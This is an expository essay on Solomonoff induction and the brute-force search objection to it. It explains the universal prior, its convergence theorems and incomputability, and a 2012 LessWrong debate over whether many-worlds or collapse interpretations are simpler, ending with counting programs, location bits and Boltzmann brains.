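# The brute-force search objection to Solomonoff induction

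## How Solomonoff induction weighs hypotheses

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting the next item in a stream of data. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous a few years later. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts by averaging over what the programs print next. Some of its advocates regard it as a solution to the problem of induction. The brute-force search objection holds that one very short program could run every possible physics and search for observers, and would then count as the simplest explanation of anything. The weight such a program gets depends on how the method counts bits.

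### Programs and their weights

An observer has received a finite string of bits, the data stream x, and wants to predict the next bit. The candidate explanations are programs for one fixed computer, the universal machine U. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, describe the kind of computer the theory needs. It has a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape, and a work tape for its calculations. The input and output tapes move in only one direction, so the machine cannot change a bit after writing it. U is universal because it can simulate every other machine of this kind. For each machine T there is a fixed string of bits that is in effect an interpreter for T. When U reads that string followed by a program p, it writes what T would have written on p alone.

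The weight of a data stream is its universal prior, M:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p for which the output of U begins with x.

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* explains that a program is minimal for x if it consists of exactly the bits that U has read when it writes the last bit of x. Without this restriction, the sum would count the same program repeatedly, with unused bits added to the end.

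In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) reaches the formula by counting. He treats all strings of some great length l as equally likely programs. A 10-bit program that prints x has 2^(l−10) extensions to length l, all of which also print x, so they make up a fraction 2^(−10) of all the strings. Each additional bit in the program halves this fraction. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when its input tape is filled by fair coin flips.

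The observer assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being a 1, where x is the data stream so far and x1 is that stream with a 1 added to the end.

Suppose that x is 010101 and that only two programs fit it. (In reality infinitely many do, and the lengths here are invented.) One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever, so it predicts that the next bit is a 0. The other is 14 bits long and prints 010101 followed by nothing but 1s. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/16,384, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of a 0, a probability of 16/17 or about 94%. If the next bit is a 1 instead, the 10-bit program drops out of the sum and the 14-bit program gets all the probability. Solomonoff induction learns only by eliminating programs in this way, and the weights of the remaining programs keep their ratios. The number of programs that make a prediction matters as well as their length. If sixteen different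 14-bit programs had fit x and predicted a 1, the odds would have been even.

### What counts and what does not

Three rules are already at work in this small example, and the dispute over brute-force search turns on them.

A program contributes to M(x) only if its output begins with the data stream x. Sunehag and Hutter (2011) state this condition explicitly in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, and they allow the machine to write more after x. (AIXI extends the method to an agent that acts as well as predicts.) If x is 110, a program whose output begins with 0110 contributes nothing to M(x), even though 110 appears from the second bit on. Adding an instruction to discard the first bit would fix this, but the instruction would count toward the program's length.

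Under the definition above, every bit that U reads adds to a hypothesis's length and lowers its weight, including bits that specify where to look or when to start printing. Hutter discusses a variant in which a scientist's background knowledge sits on an extra tape and only the bits needed in addition to it count. This gives a different prior from M, and anyone who uses it should declare what is on the extra tape.

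A program's weight in M depends on its length, not on how many steps it takes or how much memory it uses. A 200-bit program that runs a simulation for longer than the age of the universe before it writes its first bit has the same weight as a 200-bit program that writes at once. A wasteful search therefore counts as much as an efficient calculation of the same length, provided that both print the data. Some relatives of M do penalise slow programs, including the speed prior, which Hutter lists as one of the practical approximations.

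### Hypotheses that involve chance

So far every hypothesis has been a program that prints one definite string. Scientific theories often give only probabilities, and quantum mechanics is the obvious case. The general form of a probabilistic hypothesis in this theory is a semimeasure, a function ν that gives each finite string a number between 0 and 1 under two conditions:

- the empty string gets at most 1;
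- ν(x) is at least ν(x0) + ν(x1).

With equality in both places, ν is an ordinary probability measure. The inequality allows a gap, and M has one because some programs print x and then nothing more. Wood and colleagues prove that the gap in M never closes completely. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives the usual repair, due to Solomonoff, which rescales the probabilities of the next symbols at each step so that they add to 1. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, mentions another option, reading the gap as the probability that the data stream ends.

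A sum over definite programs also covers theories of chance. Suppose a 12-bit program instructs U to copy the rest of its input to the output. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the minimal program in this family that fits the data consists of the 12-bit instruction and the 100 results, so its weight is 2^(−112). The probabilistic hypothesis "the coin is fair" has a prior weight of 2^(−12) and gives the observed results a probability of 2^(−100), so the product is also 2^(−112). Under a theory of chance, the outcomes reduce the weight by the same factor whether they are written as program bits or counted as a low probability.

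Wood and colleagues turn this into a general proof. Every program that produces output on U consists of a code for some machine T, followed by an input for T. They group the programs by that code. Apart from a factor for the code's length, the sum within each group is the probability that T writes x when it runs on coin flips. Together, these machines yield every semimeasure that is computable from below, meaning that an algorithm can approximate it by an ever-rising series of values. M is therefore a mixture of all such semimeasures, each weighted by 2^(−length of its code). Earlier work had shown that the two constructions are equivalent up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues show that they define exactly the same set of priors, apart from the value for the empty string. Sunehag and Hutter remark that someone who believes only in deterministic programs, with these weights, acts just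 like someone who believes in a far larger set of random processes.

### Dominance and convergence

The mixture has an immediate consequence. Take any hypothesis ν in it, with a code of k bits, and throw away every other term of the sum. What remains is

M(x) ≥ 2^(−k) · ν(x), for every data stream x.

This property is called dominance. The probability M assigns to the data is never smaller than ν's by more than a fixed factor, which depends on the length of ν and not on the amount of data. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) expresses this in terms of losses. A predictor's loss at each step is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that arrived. The total loss of a mixture exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most k bits on every data stream, whatever its origin.

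Dominance also yields Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which he published in 1978. Let the data come from some computable source μ, either deterministic or random, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest description of μ. At each step, compare the probability that M gives to a 1 with the probability that μ gives to it, and square the difference. Then the expected total of these squared errors, over the whole infinite future, is at most

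K(μ) · ln 2 / 2,

give or take a fixed constant. (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the bound with the errors for 0 and for 1 added together, which doubles the figure.) For a source with a 1,000-bit description the limit is about 347. An error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so one should expect fewer than 35,000 errors of that size, ever. After that M and the truth have to agree closely almost all the time. The observer needs no knowledge of μ beyond the assumption that it is computable.

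This result is strong, but it only concerns totals. Hutter points out that it guarantees nothing about the next bit after a fixed number of observations, and the only general single-step bound he could derive is weak. He gives the example of a stream of n ones, which could represent n sunrises. The probability that M assigns to a 0 on the next day is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of the number n. This probability is tiny for most n but much higher when n is easy to describe. A failed sunrise after 2^20 sunrises is therefore more probable under M than one after a nearby number with no short description, because "print 2^20 ones and then a zero" is a short program.

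The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Hutter imagines a stream that repeats a single picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows for about a million errors. But once the picture has appeared, the data contain nearly all the information about the source, and a finer bound of his shows that only a small constant number of errors remain. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that Solomonoff's theorem also does not satisfactorily relate the number of wrong guesses to the number that someone who knew μ would make. Other theorems, including one in that paper, provide this relation.

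### The choice of machine

M depends on U. Since any two universal machines can simulate each other, the priors they define differ by at most a constant factor in either direction. Textbooks often stop there, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. For any program, however long and contrived, one can build a machine that runs that program if the first input bit is 1 and otherwise passes the rest of the input to U. This new machine is also universal, but on it the chosen program is one bit long, and every other program is only one bit longer than it was on U. Calling a program "very short" therefore means little without specifying the machine.

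Neth uses a stream of ten zeros to show how predictions depend on the choice of machine. "Zeros forever" is simpler than "ten zeros, then ones" on a natural machine but more complex on a suitably perverse one, so the two priors give different predictions for the eleventh bit. Hutter grants that predictions can be arbitrary when the data is shorter than a typical interpreter. He proposes putting all existing scientific knowledge before the data, which makes the string long and the choice among reasonable machines less important. Sterkenburg is less comfortable, observing that for any given string, one can afterwards choose two machines so that the ratio between the weights they give it takes any value.

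The standard defence relies on a classical theorem about Bayesian learners. As data accumulate, the priors of any two universal machines come to agree, except on a set of data streams to which those priors give probability zero.

### Why nobody can compute M

One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's weight once its output begins with x. But one can never be sure that the sum is nearly complete. A short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print the data, and it would then add its full weight, because running time does not reduce a program's weight.

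Sterkenburg gives a sharper argument, which goes back to Hilary Putnam's criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can construct a stream by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a bit to which it gave no more than one half. This stream is computable, but the predictor never succeeds on it. Since M succeeds on all computable streams and no computable predictor can, M is not computable. The predictions M(x1)/M(x) are even harder to approximate than M. An algorithm can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but the next estimate is not guaranteed to be better than the last.

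Defenders reply that M is an ideal which real methods can approximate. Neth argues that this undermines their other reply, which appeals to agreement in the long run. A usable approximation has to be computable, and by Putnam's argument it then gives probability zero to some computable stream. Two approximations may give probability zero to different streams. In that case the theorem that guaranteed eventual agreement no longer applies, and at least one of the two must assign a positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards complete disagreement. I have found no response in the literature that fully preserves both usability and guaranteed convergence.

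### Predicting data and ranking theories

All of these theorems concern M as a predictor of data. People also use M to rank theories about what exists. They look for the shortest programs that fit the data and treat them as descriptions of reality, with shorter programs being more credible. Hutter gives a theory H the prior weight 2^(−K(H)), and argues that a theory tailored to known evidence automatically gets a lower weight, because the theory has to contain that evidence.

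Sunehag and Hutter distinguish the two tasks by what the score depends on. If only the predicted bits matter, the program is only a way to represent a prediction. If the choice of program matters, the task is to identify an explanatory hypothesis, and the convergence theorem does not help with that. If the 10-bit and 14-bit programs from the earlier example had printed the same bits forever, a predictor could use either. Someone ranking theories would have to keep the odds at 16 to 1 forever, because no observation could rule out only one of them, and a different choice of machine could reverse those odds.

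Sterkenburg doubts that even M's predictive success supports a preference for simplicity. M succeeds because of its dominance, a property shared by any mixture that gives every hypothesis some weight. The same set of priors also has equivalent definitions that don't start from fair coin flips, and in those the neat link between weight and program length disappears.

It is also difficult to read an ontology off the shortest program, because the program may generate an entire universe and then pick out one observer's data from it. A physicist comparing theories would naturally want to weigh only the part that generates the universe, but M assigns its weight to the whole program.

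## The 2012 dispute over many-worlds and the objection it produced

In 2012, commenters on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, argued over whether Solomonoff induction should weigh whole programs. They were responding to a tutorial that presented the method, without equations, as the best available recipe for finding the truth. Their example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which some people on the site favoured because they thought it simpler than its rivals. One commenter raised the brute-force search objection in a reply to another, and a close variant appears in a thread under a different post.

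### Many-worlds and collapse

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wavefunction, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible outcome of a measurement. Between measurements, the wavefunction changes according to a deterministic law. If the same law also applies during measurement, the resulting state contains every outcome, each with an observer who has recorded it, even though an observer only ever records one outcome.

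Collapse theories deal with this by adding a rule that, at a measurement, one outcome becomes real at random and the others vanish. The commenters call this the Copenhagen interpretation, although many physicists who use that name treat collapse as a calculating device and not as a physical process. Many-worlds leaves out this rule, so every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the universe with a copy of the observer. Both theories have to match the frequencies that physicists record. These follow the Born rule, under which the probability of an outcome is the square of the size of its amplitude.

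The argument from simplicity is that many-worlds has one fewer law. It also has vastly more worlds, but a measure based on program length does not penalise a theory for how much it generates.

### The exchange

One reader of the tutorial had asked for the binary string that encodes Newton's second law, in order to calculate its complexity. A commenter with the user name private_messaging replied that the choice between many-worlds and collapse could be settled without it. M(x) sums only over programs whose output begins with the data stream x. Many-worlds describes all the branches together, and that description does not begin with any one observer's data, so it never enters the sum, whichever universal machine one chooses. Its code could still form part of a program that does enter, he wrote, and he gave the Copenhagen interpretation as an example. He added that none of this rules out the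 existence of many worlds.

Other readers objected. One pointed out that the same observations had led physicists to both interpretations, so the data could hardly favor Copenhagen. Another said that a program with the right output would contain the apparent collapses as special instructions, not as a general rule, and doubted that such a program amounted to the Copenhagen interpretation. private_messaging answered that a predictor behaves the same with any two programs that have identical output, whatever people call them. One reader supported him on the output rule, saying that without it a program that prints random digits would explain everything.

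He was right about the rule but applied it only to many-worlds. The collapse law does not print x by itself either. It only supplies probabilities, so a program must also be given the actual outcomes, just as the 12-bit coin-tossing program needed the 100 results written after it. Similarly, one can add to the many-worlds law an extraction program that selects one branch and prints the data of the observer in it. The combined program's output begins with x, so it belongs in the sum. The comparison then depends on how many bits each theory needs beyond its laws.

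A second commenter had complained that private_messaging never considered whether other people might reasonably settle these subtleties differently. When asked, in effect, which subtleties, the commenter replied that a program that predicts observations from a physical theory has several parts, each with its own number of bits, and someone has to decide which of those bits to count toward the physical theory. Others might be taken for granted as part of anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning about one's own place among all observers. The commenter's grounds were that every agent needs to be capable of such reasoning, even if some physical theories rely on it less than others.

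The brute-force objection was private_messaging's reply. He argued that a reasonably short program, possibly shorter than physics, could go through all theories of physics and run each for a very long time. If one may then simply search the results for observers, this program is the simplest theory. That gains nothing, because one must then carry out a second Solomonoff induction inside the first. He thought a real solution to the problem of which bits to count would have a good chance at a Fields Medal, so he saw no reason to assume that one existed. He objected to the argument for many-worlds but regarded its conclusion as possible. He suggested that people who rely on so many unstated assumptions about bits might as well appeal to Occam's razor instead of using the technical term.

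### Counting the bits for 1,000 measurements

Suppose an observer makes 1,000 measurements, each with two equally likely outcomes, and the data stream records the results. A program for the collapse theory contains the laws and reads one further bit at each measurement to decide which outcome becomes real, or 1,000 bits in all. A program for many-worlds contains the laws, computes all 2^1000 branches, and then reads an address that specifies which branch to follow at each measurement. The address also takes 1,000 bits, and they can be the same bits that the collapse program reads. Each theory's weight therefore falls by a factor of 2^1000.

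A few records would need fewer bits. For example, a record of a thousand identical results has a very short description. But there are fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the possible records can have a description shorter than 990 bits.

A commenter on the post *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* makes the same comparison and extends it to hidden-variable theories, in which unobserved properties determine measurement outcomes. In collapse theories, locating yourself requires specifying the random outcome of every collapse. In hidden-variable theories, it requires specifying the boundary conditions for the hidden properties. Since every interpretation needs this kind of information, the commenter concludes that many-worlds is still strictly simpler, because it needs no mechanism for collapse or hidden variables.

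An opponent in the same discussion replies that the many-worlds program needs code for selecting the observer's branch, whether or not anyone calls it a mechanism. The collapse program has instructions for discarding branches as it runs, and the many-worlds program has instructions for picking one out, so neither is simply the other with a piece removed. Which set of instructions is shorter probably depends on how one encodes programs. Another participant divides the task into locating a branch and locating an observer within it, and notes that locating the observer seems to take the same number of bits under every interpretation. The remaining difference between the two theories is a fixed number of bits that no further measurement can change. That difference can still matter, since 20 bits change the relative prior probability by a factor of about a million, but nobody can compare the shortest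 programs for two versions of physics with anything close to the precision needed to measure it.

The count becomes more interesting when the odds are uneven. Let outcome A have a probability of 0.9 and outcome B a probability of 0.1, so that a typical record contains 900 As and 100 Bs. An efficient code spends log2(1/p) bits on an outcome with probability p. This is about 0.152 bits for an A and 3.32 bits for a B, and the whole record comes to

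900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32 ≈ 469 bits.

No program can read 0.152 of a bit, but it can read a single number that encodes many outcomes. The first nine tenths of the line from 0 to 1 represent records that begin with A, and the last tenth represents records that begin with B. Each part is divided in the same proportion for the second outcome, and so on for all 1,000. The record then corresponds to an interval of length 0.9^900 × 0.1^100, or about 2^(−469), so a binary number with about 469 digits can identify a point inside it. The collapse program can use this number to generate its outcomes, and the many-worlds program can use it as the address of a branch.

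Naive branch counting treats all branches as equally likely, whatever their amplitudes. Each fork then adds one full bit to the address, making it 1,000 bits long. The extra 531 bits reduce the weight by a factor of nearly 10^160. Branch counting also makes the wrong predictions. Fewer than one branch in 10^161 contains 100 Bs or fewer, so an observer who counted branches should have expected roughly 500 Bs, and would still give even odds on the next measurement.

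Using M does not commit anyone to that mistake, because the sum also includes programs that use the better code. That code saves about 0.53 bits per measurement. If its decoding instructions took 50 bits (an invented figure), the savings would exceed their length after about 95 measurements. But those instructions serve the same function as the Born rule, and they count toward the length of the many-worlds program just as they do for collapse.

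The bits needed beyond the laws and the decoding instructions are then as follows.

| Hypothesis | Even odds | Odds of 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse, outcomes coded by the Born rule | 1,000 | 469 |
| Many-worlds, address coded by the Born rule | 1,000 | 469 |
| Many-worlds, all branches counted equally | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Many-worlds, address free | 0 | 0 |

When location bits are free, as in the last row, many-worlds gains a factor of 2^469 or 2^1000 over collapse, and the gain grows with every measurement. But many-worlds has a branch for every possible record, so a record of 1,000 Bs now fits the theory exactly as well as a typical one, and the theory no longer favours either outcome of the next measurement.

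With a free address, many-worlds is no longer a semimeasure. It assigns 1 to x, to x0 and to x1, but in a semimeasure the values for x0 and x1 can't add up to more than the value for x. Summed over all possible records of 1,000 measurements, its "probabilities" come to 2^1000. The dominance and convergence theorems don't cover such a function. Getting predictions from it requires dividing a total of 1 among the branches, which brings back the address bits. An equal division requires 1,000 bits, and one that follows the Born rule requires 469.

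### The objection in numbered steps

The search program takes this one level further, from the branches of one universe to all computable universes. With the assumptions written out, the argument runs:

1. **Location bits are free.** A theory's weight depends only on the length of its world program q, and the theory fits the data if x turns up for some observer anywhere in what q generates.
2. A short program can list every world program and run them all by dovetailing, which means giving each a few steps in turn.
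3. This search program is shorter than any world program that contains the laws of our own physics.
4. At least one world program generates an observer who receives x.
5. Therefore x turns up somewhere in what the search program generates, and the search program fits the data.
6. Therefore the search program has more weight than our physics, whatever x happens to be.
7. Some of the observers who have received x go on to receive a 0 and others a 1. The search program therefore predicts nothing until someone weighs the universes inside it against each other.

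The argument has two separate conclusions. In step 6, which is about ranking theories, the search program becomes the simplest account of what exists, and no evidence can ever count against it. Step 7 is about prediction. Anyone who accepts the search program has to find weights for all the world programs in it, which was the original task, and so ends up with one induction inside another. Someone could accept the first conclusion as a reason to believe that every computable universe exists and still face the problem in the second. How serious that problem is depends on whether the inner weights differ from the outer ones.

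The objection assumes that location bits are free. Without that premise, the rule that private_messaging used against many-worlds also applies to the search program. The output of a program that runs all universes does not begin with x, except by accident, so the program contributes nothing to M(x). One can add an extraction program to read out x, but then its bits count. The objection therefore applies to people who rank theories by the length of their laws alone, because their method must rank the search program above the theory they prefer. It does not refute Solomonoff induction as Solomonoff defined it.

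Step 3's assumption that the search program is shorter than the laws of physics is also uncertain. The program needs little more than a loop that counts through binary strings and an interpreter to run them, and a universal machine is already an interpreter. But no one has written down the complete laws of physics, so no one knows how long they are, and a different choice of machine could reverse the comparison. private_messaging wrote only that the search program *can* be shorter than physics. Still, a defender of free location bits would not want the method to give sensible results only if the laws of nature are shorter than a simple loop.

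The version under *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* leaves out the search for observers. The commenter says that a theory needs to locate the observer within whatever it generates, and that without this requirement the simplest explanation is an "iterator through all possible physical theories". If the bits needed to locate the observer aren't counted, the two versions are equivalent, because a built-in search would only make the program longer. The commenter adds that even if those bits were counted correctly, people don't know the shortest program for any theory, so they are likely to prefer whichever theory they find easiest to compress.

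### What many-worlds would need

In the same discussion, a participant who knows the earlier literature concedes that many-worlds does not help much in explaining an observer's data stream within Solomonoff induction, compared with a program that computes the wavefunction and then samples experiences by some anthropic rule, weighted by squared amplitude. That program already does everything the predictor needs, and calling the unsampled experiences real does not make it shorter. The participant says the point was fairly well known on the site and traces related discussions back to the 1990s.

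The same commenter adds that many-worlds would help if the Born probabilities could be derived directly from the theory. A many-worlds program would then not need instructions stating the Born rule, while a collapse program still would. If those instructions took 30 bits (again an invented figure), many-worlds would be favored by a factor of about a billion. This advantage would stay constant, because both theories would still need 469 bits for a typical record at odds of 9 to 1. The commenter mentions one candidate, the economist Robin Hanson's "mangled worlds" proposal, in which large worlds disrupt small ones and counting the survivors is supposed to yield the Born rule. The commenter thought no account of this type had good support at the time.

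The critic of many-worlds argues that Solomonoff induction gives physicists a reason to look for something that predicts more than the probabilities, such as an objective process of collapse with its own law. A short law that determined each outcome would save nearly all of the 469 bits, and the saving would grow with every measurement. Another participant replies that nobody knows whether such a law exists, and is inclined to think it does not.

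The commenter who makes the concession also separates the complexity of physical laws from anthropic penalties, meaning how much a theory is marked down for the observer's position within it. People disagree far more about the penalties than about the simplicity of laws. Solomonoff induction commits to one answer about the penalties because it weights positions by the length of their descriptions. An observer at an easily described place therefore gets more weight than a neighbour whose position takes more bits to state. The failed sunrise after 2^20 days was an example of the same peculiarity. Many people who accept that shorter laws are more credible would not accept that observers in easily described positions deserve more weight, and they have some reason to want the two kinds of bits kept separate.

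### The case for free location bits

Nobody in either thread developed this wish into a full defence of free location bits, but a good one can be made. It starts from the ordinary scientific practice of judging laws separately from circumstances. Nobody counts it against Newton's theory of gravity that an astronomer has to specify which planet she is standing on. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on how complexity relates to minds and evolution, observes that no theory of physics could seem even remotely possible if it got an Occam penalty the size of the universe. A credible measure has to penalize a theory for its rules and not for everything those rules produce.

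The essay also notes that a closed system cannot increase its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it, unless it contains a source of true randomness. In quantum mechanics, this favours many-worlds. Collapse is truly random, so 1,000 measurements with even odds typically add 1,000 bits to the description of a collapsing universe. They don't lengthen the description of a many-worlds universe, because all the outcomes follow from its laws. In that universe, the 1,000 bits describe where the observer is, and it seems odd to count them if the question is what exists.

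There is also an argument from fairness. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a proposal for how an agent should form hypotheses about a universe it is part of, starts from the fact that modern physics gives no observer a privileged role. The laws alone therefore do not describe what any particular agent sees. A hypothesis also needs "bridge rules" that specify the agent's location and translate between, say, a quantum wavefunction and the pixel values on a camera, and these rules make it considerably longer. A theory that put the observer at the centre could do without much of this. Penalizing a hypothesis for the length of its bridge rules thus favours the kind of observer-centred theory that scientists have learned to distrust.

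Finally, free bits have a respectable precedent in Hutter's extra tape for background knowledge. Perhaps the observer's location belongs there as well.

This case is convincing for some location bits and fails for others. One kind encodes the general instructions for reading an observer's data out of a universe. If every theory uses the same instructions, counting these bits doesn't change the ranking, because it divides every weight by the same number. If some theories need only part of the instructions, leaving the bits out shifts the ranking by a fixed amount. That choice is defensible, and it at least partly answers the worry about self-centred theories. It is also the most natural reading of the second commenter's proposal, since that comment is about the reasoning that every agent must be capable of.

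Unlike background knowledge, the address of a branch grows with the data and depends on which data arrived. Background knowledge can go onto Hutter's extra tape before the observations begin, but the address can go there only after the 1,000 outcomes are known, because it contains them. If the tape doesn't count toward the program's length, the program can reproduce the data by copying it from there. private_messaging's reply addressed this problem by objecting to taking bits for granted when a search can run through all their possible *values*. That objection is decisive against leaving the address out of the count, but it has little force against leaving out the instructions.

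A defender might count the choice of a universe toward a hypothesis's length but not the address of a branch. This would penalize the search program, which has to specify one universe among all the computable ones, only if the defender could define a universe independently of program length. The search program also has a single short law, and every universe follows from it just as every branch follows from the law of quantum mechanics. Program length doesn't determine where one universe ends and the next begins. Nobody in the two threads offered an independent definition, and even with one, all 2^1000 records would still fit many-worlds equally well.

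A better compromise is to count the address in the likelihood instead of the prior. The second commenter mentioned both options, speaking of bits counted against "the prior or likelihood" of a theory. The prior weight of a world then depends only on the length of q, as the physicist wants, and is multiplied by the probability that an observer in that world receives x. For many-worlds with the Born rule and odds of 9 to 1, this probability is 2^(−469) for a typical record, so the product is the same as if the address had been counted in the prior. For the search program, the second factor is x's share of everything that all its observers receive, and there is a general proof that counting location in this way removes the program's advantage.

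This arrangement also deals with the astronomer's complaint, because a larger universe loses weight only if observers who receive x make up a smaller fraction of it. Suppose that a new theory implies 1,024 times as many planets as the old one, and that the same fraction of them has an observer who receives x. The address of each planet is then 10 bits longer, which divides its weight by 1,024, but 1,024 times as many addresses lead to x. M is the sum of the weights of all these addresses, so the total stays the same.

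## Worlds that contain every possible observation

A program can generate a world that contains any given data stream without simulating any physics. Two very crude programs do this, and their bits are easy to count because they contain neither laws nor observers. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2010) lists world models roughly in order of size, starting with the Earth-centred cosmos of antiquity and ending with these two.

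### Random digits and binary numbers

One of the two programs prints random digits. Hutter imagines a high-resolution film of the whole history of the observable universe, stored as a finite string of bits. An infinite sequence of fair coin tosses contains this string infinitely often with probability 1. It also contains every observer's data stream. Coin tossing would therefore count as a theory of everything if such a theory only had to contain a description of our universe.

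A universal machine cannot toss coins, so this program has to take its random bits from the input tape, as the 12-bit copying program did. The other program needs no chance. It counts in binary and prints the numbers without gaps: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110, 111, 1000, 1001 and so on. Its output begins

1101110010111011110001001...

The decimal version of this sequence is called Champernowne's number, and Hutter calls the binary version the "All-a-Carte" theory. The binary sequence contains every finite binary string. A string that starts with a 1 is itself a binary number, so the count eventually reaches it. If a string starts with a 0, putting a 1 in front of it gives a binary number that contains it, and the count reaches that number too.

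A program that counts needs only a few instructions. Hutter judges it easily shorter than a program that runs all computable universes, and that program easily shorter than one for known physics. If location bits were left out of a theory's length, the counting program would be a better theory than either.

### What an address costs

Suppose an observer's data stream x is 101110111. This string first appears at the ninth digit of the sequence, where five, six and seven are written in a row in binary. But the sequence also contains 750, which in binary is x followed by a 0, and 751, which is x followed by a 1. It likewise contains every other x with every possible continuation. A theory explains data by making some data more probable than others, and a sequence that contains everything does not do that by itself. Hutter compares such a sequence to a perfect map, which is useless to people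 who don't know where on it they are.

Making a prediction requires an extraction program that specifies where to start reading. Hutter argues that to locate a number u, this program must be long enough to encode u itself, because u is the u-th number in the sequence and so its address is u. In the example, x is the 375th number, and 375 in binary is 101110111.

A different system of addresses, such as counting digits instead of numbers, can't help much, because there are too few short addresses. There is one address of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, for a total of 2^k − 1 addresses shorter than k bits. Each can point to at most one string of a given length, so fewer than 2^k strings of that length can have addresses shorter than k bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the same count to programs in general and notes that it overestimates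 how many strings have short programs, because some short programs never finish and others duplicate each other's output. Addresses in the binary sequence are even more wasteful, since every string occurs infinitely often and so has infinitely many addresses.

There are 2^n strings of n bits, so a fraction of less than 2^(−c) have an address more than c bits shorter than the string. The records of 1,000 measurements in the previous section were an example with c = 10. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), over 90% of strings of any length cannot be shortened by more than 4 bits, and over 99% cannot be shortened by more than 7.

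Even if we assigned the shortest addresses first, the average address for an n-bit string would be about n − 2 bits long. But the input tape has no gaps, so U must be able to recognise where an address ends. This requires that no address be the beginning of another, which raises the average length to at least n bits.

Some strings appear early. As the 375th number, 101110111 starts at digit 2,865, but it first appears at digit 9, and 9 takes only four bits to write, though the extraction program must also state how many digits to read. By the counting argument, few strings can be located with so few bits. Counting determines which strings appear early, so there is no reason to expect an observer's data among them.

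Unlike typical strings, real data contain regularities, and the address of a regular string can be easy to describe even if it is a huge number. For example, the phrase "10 repeated 500,000 times" describes the address of a million-digit number in very few bits. But that phrase already states the law behind the data, so a program could use it to print the data directly, without counting up to that number. In general, a program can compute any string x from its address and length, so a description of the two can be shorter than the shortest program for x by at most a fixed number of bits. Hutter's rule for choosing among theories adds the length of the description of the observer's location to the length of the world program, which turns the All-a-Carte theory from the shortest candidate into the longest.

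### A position drawn at random

A defender of the sequence could assume that the observer is at a random position instead of specifying one. No probability distribution gives equal weight to infinitely many positions, but the defender can draw a position uniformly from the first N and let N grow. In the limit, every string of n bits occurs with the same frequency, 2^(−n). For any string x, the strings x0 and x1 are one bit longer, so each occurs half as often as x. Half of the occurrences of x are therefore followed by a 0 and half by a 1.

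This is exact only in the limit. Every binary number starts with a 1, so 15 of the first 25 digits are 1s. Among numbers with k digits, the share of 1s is 1/2 + 1/(2k), which is 52.5% for 20-digit numbers and 50.05% for 1,000-digit numbers. Random digits have no such bias.

An observer who has seen 1,000 ones in a row must therefore assign a probability of 1/2 to another one. Each new bit rules out half of the remaining positions, but the rest always split evenly between those followed by a one and those followed by a zero, unlike the weighted programs in M. The observer therefore never gets better at predicting the next bit.

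Hutter connects this to the No Free Lunch theorems, which originally concerned methods for finding the minimum of a function. Averaged over all possible functions, all such methods perform equally well if they never test the same point twice. Likewise, if all strings are equally likely, predicting that the last bit will repeat works exactly as well as predicting the opposite. He considers such results irrelevant in practice, because almost all the functions and strings in these averages are pure noise. His derivation of M instead draws programs uniformly, which produces a very uneven distribution over strings.

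M already includes the hypothesis that the digits are random, and including it does no harm. Hutter's example is a data stream of the binary digits of π, which look like coin tosses. Suppose a program for π takes 212 bits (an invented figure). The 12-bit copying program, which represents the random hypothesis, starts with 2^200 times as much weight, but its weight halves with every digit. After 200 digits the two programs have equal weight. After 1,000 digits, the program for π has 2^800 times as much weight as the copying program.

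### Observers made by chance

Some serious cosmological theories share the property that makes the list of binary numbers useless. Such theories go back to Ludwig Boltzmann, who in 1895 tried to explain why entropy, a measure of disorder, is low now and increasing. He proposed that the universe as a whole is in a state of maximum disorder and that we live in a region where order arose by chance. Similarly, in a large enough container of gas, some of the molecules will form a neat cube.

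Chance can also produce observers directly. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, describes Boltzmann brains as observers who fluctuate out of a thermal bath instead of evolving after an orderly Big Bang. Such a brain could have any memories, including a complete but false memory of a life on Earth. Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, uses the wider term "freak observers". These could come, for example, from evaporating black holes, whose radiation is random and so has some tiny chance of producing any object.

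*Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) states that the probability of a fluctuation of energy E appearing in empty, expanding space is proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is the temperature of that space. In the standard cosmological model, T is about 2 × 10^(−34) electronvolts in the distant future, so the exponent for one kilogram of matter is about −3 × 10^69. The probability is extremely small, but if the vacuum is stable, the empty, expanding phase lasts forever, and everything with a non-zero probability happens infinitely often.

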